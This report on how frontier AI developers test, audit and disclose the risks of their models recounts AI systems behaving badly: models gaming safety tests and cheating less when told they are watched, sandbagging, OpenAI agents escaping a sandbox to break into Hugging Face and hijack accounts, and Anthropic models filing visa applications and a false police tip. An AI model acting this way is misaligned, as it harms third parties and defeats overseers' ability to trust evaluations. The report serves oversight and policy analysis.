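Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have published frameworks, and the table shows what those five disclosed about their flagship models. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, disclosed no elicitation methods.

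| Company and model | Repeated attempts | Tests without safeguards | How results feed into the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 trials per challenge in a hacking test | Yes, for weapons and AI research | Scores and expert judgement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 12 in hacking puzzles, 4 in a protein test | Yes | Some scores set in advance, then review |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No number given | Outside testers had some safeguards off | An alert threshold below the critical level |
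| Meta, Muse Spark | Up to 30 in a hacking test | Yes, for weapons and social engineering | Risk level with and without safeguards |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No number given | Yes | No risk level assigned |

xAI tested its model for dangerous knowledge and deception but didn't say which risk level the results put it in. The index's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. Under those conditions a test can inform the public, but it can't stop a launch.

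Anthropic ran a series of research tasks on Opus 4.7 but didn't use the scores to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Instead, it looked at whether AI progress had sped up and at the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement of how staff were using the model. That may well be better evidence than the scores, but it means outsiders can't predict the decision from a test score.

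According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on two reports, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards. A model can therefore reach the warning level on every capability test and still be released if OpenAI's leaders accept the case for the safeguards.

It is also hard to tell how well a system card supports its conclusions. One of the index's reviewers complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said that companies don't discuss how they choose which risks to test. The institute found no case, for any of the nine models, in which a company had commissioned independent experts to verify its own dangerous-capability evaluations. Readers can check whether the published results fit the conclusion, but not whether the company left out less favourable ones. The institute can't check this either,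 and acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful.

### Tests that have become too easy

Many hacking tests are puzzles in which the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all of these tests, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the puzzles in one set with a single attempt at each.

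A saturated warning test can't show that a model is safely below a threshold or how far the model has gone past the warning point.

Developers have responded with harder tests. Google wrote new challenges that simulate whole attacks in several stages. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a large amount of computing power to look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. These tests are closer to real attacks but slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI's Cyber Range has only 15 scenarios, so one or two lucky successes can noticeably change the score.

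### Models that recognise a test

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, produced reasoning that described the scenario it was given as probably fictional.

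In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they tested did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The study covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

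The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. But telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

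Other results point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

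peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and these figures come from a single type of task. It may seem to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test makes no difference. But the added line also told the model roughly what the test was measuring, and that is the kind of information that changed behaviour in their study too.

Models that notice they are being tested are mainly a problem for tests of what a model tends to do. Noticing a test won't enable a model to write a working attack if it couldn't already, but a model that can write one might deliberately fail, which researchers call sandbagging. Google looks for sandbagging with automated checks and reads some test transcripts by hand. OpenAI has started to track the gap between test behaviour and real use, which should help, but it can do this only for models that people already use.

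### A direct measurement with 153 novices

Even a well-run test of a model doesn't measure what a person can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories commonly use this virus to carry genes into cells, and it is not dangerous. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Both groups received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory work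 or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

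This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because only nine people finished the sequence. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

They then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The people with AI also got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

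Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests in parts of biology, but the novices couldn't turn much of that knowledge into results. When they asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice. Two-fifths of the group with AI never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

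A company that relies on written tests may therefore overestimate how much its model helps beginners. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested models from mid-2025, and people with more practice or better tools might get more help from those models. They also simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Because the trial measured how much AI helped typical novices with particular skills, it doesn't show whether a determined group could carry out a whole project.

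The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, was one of the funders and advised on the design, but had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in, which leaves little room for a funder's interests to affect the main finding.

A trial like this takes a lot of work. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours of paid time. The trial also needed staff, materials and a fully equipped laboratory. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was running.

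No company could repeat this trial before every release without slowing down a great deal. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models, though Anthropic had run smaller ones for Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. It would be more practical to run a large trial every year or so and use it to interpret the results of cheaper tests. If novices get little help from a model that scores 90% on a written test, a score of 90% is a poor warning that a model can help novices, and developers could choose a harder test.

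### What government evaluators agree on

Government evaluators have begun to write down what a good test requires. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* on discussions among ten members of an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members listed eight points of agreement after meeting in San Diego in 2025.

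1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it, and say so in their report.
2. They should explain their methods and choices well enough that others could, in principle, repeat the work.
3. They should fit the test to its purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in expected use.
4. They should check quality both when designing the test and when reading the results, for example by going through transcripts.
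5. They should report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they used.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to people who aren't specialists.
7. They should make the results robust and applicable outside the test, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic tools and costs.
8. They should consider how models and safeguards perform in different languages and cultures.

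Several of these principles would improve the system cards. A company that followed the seventh would report the 6% limit alongside a result of no successes in 50 trials. A company that followed the third would say whether it had tested the most a skilled attacker could achieve or what an ordinary user would get, as Hong and colleagues did. But the principles don't specify whether a company must test the final version, whether it must finish testing before its staff start using the model, or what result should stop a release.

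The network also left several questions open. Members haven't settled whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They don't know what to prioritize when money, staff and time are short, including how much to devote to elicitation. They are unsure how much to publish about their methods when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They think standard report templates could be useful, but disagree about how flexible these should be.

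The last question is how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and settings, rather than the model alone. The members agree that evaluators should do this but disagree on the best way. Google's first answer about Deep Think cited evaluations of the underlying model rather than the whole system. The public was using that model with a new way of reasoning, and the combination had scored far higher.

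## How much can outside evaluators and governments check?

Developers decide which model government evaluators can access, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off, so evaluators may be unable to run a test even when they agree on how to do it well. Companies tend to call any outside involvement "external testing", but the term covers three activities that require different access and are used to answer different questions.

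### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outsiders can test a model by sending it tasks through an interface, much as a customer would. They can also review the developer's own evidence and judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion, or audit the developer by checking whether it did what its policy required.

| | Testing the model | Reviewing the evidence | Auditing the company |
|---|---|---|---|
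| Question | What can the model do? | Do the results support the conclusion? | Did the company follow its policy? |
| Access to the model | The release version, and one without refusals or filters | Often none | Enough to repeat some of the company's tests |
| Documents and staff | Very few | Full results, transcripts, answers from the people who ran the tests | Dated decisions, security records, interviews |
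| Time | Long enough for many attempts | Long enough to ask questions and get answers | Continuing, since models and practices change |
| Control of publication | Usually the company, until release | Depends on the contract | Ideally the auditor, with secrets removed |

Suppose a company's policy bars most staff from using a new model until the company has finished its hacking tests. A tester can measure how well the model hacks, and a reviewer can say whether the company's scores justify calling the model safe. Only an auditor, who sees when the last test was run and when staff got access, can say whether the company followed its policy.

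Many arguments about particular companies are of this last kind. Outside testers measured the hacking skill of GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, but the dispute was about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for internal use, which more testing through an interface wouldn't have settled. When Google updated Deep Think, an auditor could have looked up which model was running and when Google had tested it.

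### The access announced at Bletchley

After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. According to a news report of his speech, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave to a British government taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute.

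In 2024 critics accused leading companies of breaking this promise by failing to give the institute access to new models before release. But nobody has published a written promise. The government's press release gave both sides a role in testing, but it didn't specify how much notice the institute would get or whether it would see a version without safeguards.

The critics' best evidence is that the companies didn't deny having agreed to something when asked for comment. But the "agreement" may have been only a conversation at the summit, and nobody may have worked out the details. Some companies probably went against the spirit of an informal understanding, but no one can identify a specific written commitment that they broke.

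### What the companies allow now

The fullest public account of current practice comes from a Future of Life Institute survey that asked companies about outside testing of their best public models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, though not to every question.

| Company | Outside testers it named | Most access it gave | How findings become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | British and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | A version not trained to refuse | Several routes, usually after company review |
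| Anthropic | Britain's AI Security Institute, for hacking | Not stated | Evaluators may publish after company review, or Anthropic summarises |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Relevant filters off | Google DeepMind writes a summary |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | A version not trained to refuse | Not stated |
| Z.ai | None | None | None |

Anthropic's entry understates its outside testing, since the company referred the institute to its system cards for the rest. Meta's full list overstates its outside testing, because it includes Deloitte and other firms that helped Meta model threats, design experiments and interpret results. This work is useful, but it is closer to advising Meta on its own tests than to checking them.

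OpenAI gave the most detail. Its testers received early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final launch candidates, which addresses the worry that they had tested the wrong version. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, looked for sandbagging. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's knowledge of biology. Irregular, the US center and Britain's institute tested its hacking ability. Britain's institute also saw prototype safeguards, the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and the monitoring models' private reasoning. An attacker wouldn't normally have this access, so the institute could look for weaknesses much faster than an outsider.

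METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had early access to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI flagship model, but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. It was already working with OpenAI on a longer pilot that regularly assesses the risks of automated AI research and loss of control. That may be a better use of its time than another launch-week test, but METR's limited capacity also shows how few organisations can do this work. Apollo Research appears on three of the four lists of testers.

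The two companies that said how long their testers had access both chose "more than two weeks" for the longest continuous period, from a list that also offered more than three weeks and more than five. The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory took eight weeks, so an outsider couldn't run a similar trial in that time, even with enough money and staff.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also capped the number of queries, although they allowed more than ordinary customers get. Caps can matter a great deal because ruling out a success rate above 1% takes 299 straight failures on each task, or about 15,000 runs for 50 tasks. If each run took an hour, a team with two weeks would have to run about 45 at a time, day and night.

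Companies also choose their testers and often pay them. OpenAI listed the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it, but didn't include Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio in that group. It gives evaluators free use of its models if they need it and doesn't count this as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind said it pays evaluators for their time, checks their independence, and doesn't make payment depend on what they conclude. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who embarrasses a company still might not get the next contract.

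The companies have the most control over publication. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run after a model's release, but they need its approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards.

There are decent reasons for this, since testers may see trade secrets or learn how to defeat a safeguard that the company hasn't fixed. Government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private too. Company review also doesn't always soften a report. METR published one after OpenAI had reviewed it, and said that it had made no changes to its "conclusions, takeaways or tone". But readers know this only because METR told them, and they couldn't tell from a published report alone if an evaluator had agreed to drop an awkward finding.

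American government testing began with similar private agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

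### The US government's 30 days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the national security agencies a much larger role. The order has three main steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it.
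2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can repair their systems before attackers have it.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company that handed over its model for three days would still fit the description. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

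This is narrow for government testing, covering hacking but not biological weapons or automated AI research. The threshold is secret and the order requires confidentiality protections, so a company could pass or fail without the public knowing. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss important models if developers decline to join, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

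The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework. The administration says it finished on 1 August, but it hasn't published the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

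On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 AI framework records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions for this document, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

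The government has a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to do well (or badly) on them. The case for keeping the whole framework secret seems weaker, because an attacker would learn very little from a list of participants, the length of the review and the name of the official who decides.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing a covered model with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose the early access it now has to American models, and the public would lose one of the few testers that sometimes publish their findings.

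### Is it a licensing system?

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its newly released public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on use by foreigners, but in practice Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody. They came back on 1 July.

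On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it offered a preview only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

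The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing, because the government sets the standard, helps choose who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. A company that has seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days will take a government "request" seriously. The article also warns that secret rules could allow favouritism. A president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give early access to political allies.

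The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank, but the argument isn't limited to liberals. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, and treats the events of June as confirmation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. It notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. These critics object less to the government stopping a model than to the fact that nobody can say what rule it applied.

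The opposite argument begins with the order's text. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), drawing on the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that developers decide whether to take part and when to release. The order doesn't let the government approve, reject or change a model, or require a company to wait if the testers haven't finished. Just Security adds that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The action against Anthropic also relied on export control, a different power, and came seven weeks before the framework existed.

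The legal argument is correct about the law. A licensing law would bar a company from releasing a model until the government agreed, whereas here the company may release it unless the government finds some other power to stop it. But courts can block an unlawful permit system only if somebody sues, and OpenAI cooperated instead. A company about to launch a product can't wait months for a judge. So "licensing" fairly describes how the launch of GPT-5.6 worked in practice, though not the law. The public can't read the seven pages that largely determine whether launches still work this way.

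Even with a real licence, the public wouldn't know whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The NSA's tests can show how well a model hacks, but the order doesn't provide for anyone to compare the company's conduct with its published policy, which is an auditor's job.

### What "hire an external auditor" could mean

The six companies that signed the September accord have to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no agreed definition of the auditor's job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most developed proposal. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal requires the auditor to have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

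Because audits differ in how much they can prove, the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risk across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
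| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

At AAL-1, a clean report means roughly that the auditor found no problem in what the company chose to show. Until AAL-4 becomes possible, even a very good auditor can't rule out that a company is skillfully hiding evidence of a problem.

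The accord doesn't require any particular level of access. A company could sign any of three very different contracts and say it had met the deadline. It could pay a firm to test its next model for two weeks, or to read its safety report and comment on the reasoning. Or it could let the auditor read internal records, interview staff and check each control against the company's policy. The first two mostly match what companies already do.

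Only the third contract would come close to AAL-2. Its requirements would include records of who made each safety decision and information about how the company uses its computing power. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover models that only staff can use. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would have learned little about the conditions in which OpenAI ran the security test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

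The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, so at first an auditor may have nothing definite to audit against. The auditor could still help make the standards clear enough to check, but it would then be judging rules it had helped to write, which is one reason to want standards from another source.

The companies that need an audit will also choose the auditor and presumably pay for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Some of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would probably both benefit from a large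 market for audits. The proposal therefore deserves close scrutiny, although many of the other authors have no such interest and the proposed protections would make auditors' work harder.

The paper argues that companies already share their most valuable secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. It makes this point in response to the common objection that no company will open such secrets to outsiders. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report would go to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and the public would get a shorter or redacted version. The accord doesn't require this public version.

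Audits also go out of date, because a company may change its model, filters or monitoring within days of the auditor's visit. The paper therefore recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they no longer do. It also recommends combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and a new check after any major release or serious incident. A single report each year would miss most of the models released in between.

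### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a different arrangement, in which resident evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access". ABC News reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would monitor safety practices on site. Anthropic has begun to do this. METR's pilot at OpenAI had moved towards regular assessment before the company backed the plan, though that isn't necessarily the same as resident access.

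The largest gain is time, since evaluators who stay don't have to fit their work into the two or three weeks before a launch. They could notice that staff had started to use a model before its tests were complete, or that a control described in the framework was switched off. Talking to the people who run the tests might also reveal problems that nobody would have put in a report and that a visiting tester might not know to ask about.

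"Employee-like" access could mean many things, however, because employees at a large company don't all see the same things. An engineer may see training code but not the board's papers, and very few people can see everything. Employees also sign confidentiality agreements and generally can't publish criticism of a product without permission. An evaluator with an employee's access and restrictions would learn far more than today's testers do, but might be able to tell the public less.

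Evaluators who work for months in the same building as the people they are supposed to check may also become friends with them, or come to share their view of which risks are normal. Rotating the evaluators would help, but they would know less about the company.

Much therefore depends on the contracts. A useful contract would specify who chooses the evaluators, which records they can open without asking, and what they may publish if the company objects. It should also specify whether they can take serious findings to the government, and whether the company can end the arrangement over findings it dislikes, which would leave them little more independent than ordinary employees.

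## What information do companies share, and with whom?

Resident evaluators may soon learn a lot about a few companies. Everyone else depends on what developers choose to tell them, and developers share quite different information with the public, governments, rival companies and trusted researchers.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". That condition could apply to both exceptions or only to commercial secrets, in which case any added risk, however small, would justify withholding information. Neither exception applies to sharing information with trusted actors such as home governments.

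All of this concerns how a company carries out its commitments on thresholds, tests and safeguards, and none of it covers incidents. In Seoul, companies promised to "work toward information sharing", but they did not promise to tell anyone in particular by a set deadline if a model broke into somebody else's computers.

### The public

The main public document is the system card. The 2023 and Seoul commitments include public reporting but set no deadline for it. The lack of a deadline mattered in three releases in 2025.

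Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. But within days it had offered the model free to everyone who used the Gemini app, so the experimental label did little to limit access.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no system card. A spokesperson said the model wasn't at the frontier and wouldn't get one, and OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3. This is the best of the explanations, because the commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023 cover only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. But OpenAI decides which of its models are important enough to need a report.

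xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. It had presented Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world, so it couldn't use OpenAI's argument. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That was some reassurance, but nobody outside could see the results while people were already using the model.

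The main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 compare well with these. OpenAI published a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra in September and a safety report for GPT-6.2 in November, and Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Reporting may now be weaker for updates to existing models. In February 2026, Google's improved Deep Think mode was available for a week before the company published a card for the model that probably powered it.

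A card can also be published on time but contain little information. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card's passage on training data, which lists public web pages, private data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to their use, and data Anthropic generated itself. A reader couldn't tell from this list whether the data included genetic sequences of viruses, which would bear on whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

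Readers can check whether a card exists and when it came out, but rarely whether it is complete, and sometimes the company doesn't know either. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from its models as "very low". It later discovered that filters against biological weapons had been off on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers, which the report had not considered. Anthropic then raised its assessment to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

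Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems. An outsider could not have caught the mistake by reading the February report, and the public knows of it only because Anthropic published the correction.

### Governments: the Hugging Face break-in

Companies have promised to give governments more detail than they give the public, but have not set a timetable. Two incidents in 2026 show how this sharing worked when something went wrong.

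In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The table shows who learned what. The entries for 16, 19 and 20 July are based on *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent. OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack has affected OpenAI |
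| 19 July | OpenAI finds an attack on its own systems and begins cancelling stolen credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials too, learns that it already has, and realises that its own agents were the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses that its agents also got into accounts on four services, and says it will notify the owners |
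| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI told the public quickly, a day after it understood what had happened. But according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already discovered the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. So officials first heard of the break-in from the victim, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after somebody had notified the FBI.

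It is much less clear what OpenAI told the government. On 23 July The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. The White House's cyber office and OpenAI had not answered similar questions. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The spokesperson did not give a date or name the agencies, so readers cannot tell from this answer whether OpenAI was prompt.

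The other victims waited longer for a public account. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had not named the four services. Modal Labs, a technology company, confirmed that the agent had accessed its systems.

OpenAI released the details slowly. On 24 July, after executives at other AI companies had demanded more information, it promised a technical report in a statement carried by Fortune, but gave no date. The report appeared about five weeks after the first announcement. It included uncomfortable findings, such as that OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's decision to include that finding suggests it was probably not just protecting its reputation.

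Still, outsiders were learning new things in September, when CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers had found that OpenAI agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May.

Outsiders can check this incident better than most because Hugging Face had its own records. The two companies' first accounts differed materially on how the agents got in. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own network, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's account.

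Members of Congress had no better access to the evidence. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar calls OpenAI's reply of 31 August "insufficient" because the company hadn't released the logs he had requested. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists questions for Congress to ask, including whether OpenAI had any internal rule about when staff must report such an incident to its leaders, the people affected and the government. If it had no such rule, its staff had to improvise in July, and the speed of the next disclosure would depend on who was on duty.

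### Governments: the visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic told the US government about incidents involving one of its test models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the State Department's account. The model had used the department's public website to submit one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them, and the model didn't hack the department's systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October and the White House's Super Intelligence Force the next day.

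Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they then found the tip in their records, marked as spam (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)).

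That criticism combines the time Anthropic took to notice with the time it took to tell anyone. The table separates these two delays and includes three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, with dates from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Incident | It happened | The company found out | It told those affected | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
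| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July (it could reach two of the three) | 30 July |
| Anthropic: murder tip | 18 July | Probably late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

In every row, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its break-ins, then three days, including a weekend, to contact the victims. It took at least four months to discover the first visa application, then one to two and a half weeks to tell the State Department.

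Criticism of Anthropic for late notification is partly fair. It had shown in July that it could contact victims within three days, but it was slower in October, when the victims included the government. It may have needed time to review a larger batch of incidents, but it could have sent a short warning first. But telling everyone on the day of discovery would have shortened the nearly twelve-week delay for the police by at most a couple of weeks, while better monitoring could have removed most of the rest.

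Anthropic published its own report on the evening of 9 October. It confirmed the Philadelphia incident but gave no details about the other agencies, so the public learned about the visas from the State Department.

### The task force's demand

The Super Intelligence Force responded that day with a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then put right any harm. It said this was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force told Anthropic it expected full transparency with the public as well as with those affected. As Curi and colleagues note, the task force didn't explain in the statement how the government would enforce these demands or what the penalty would be.

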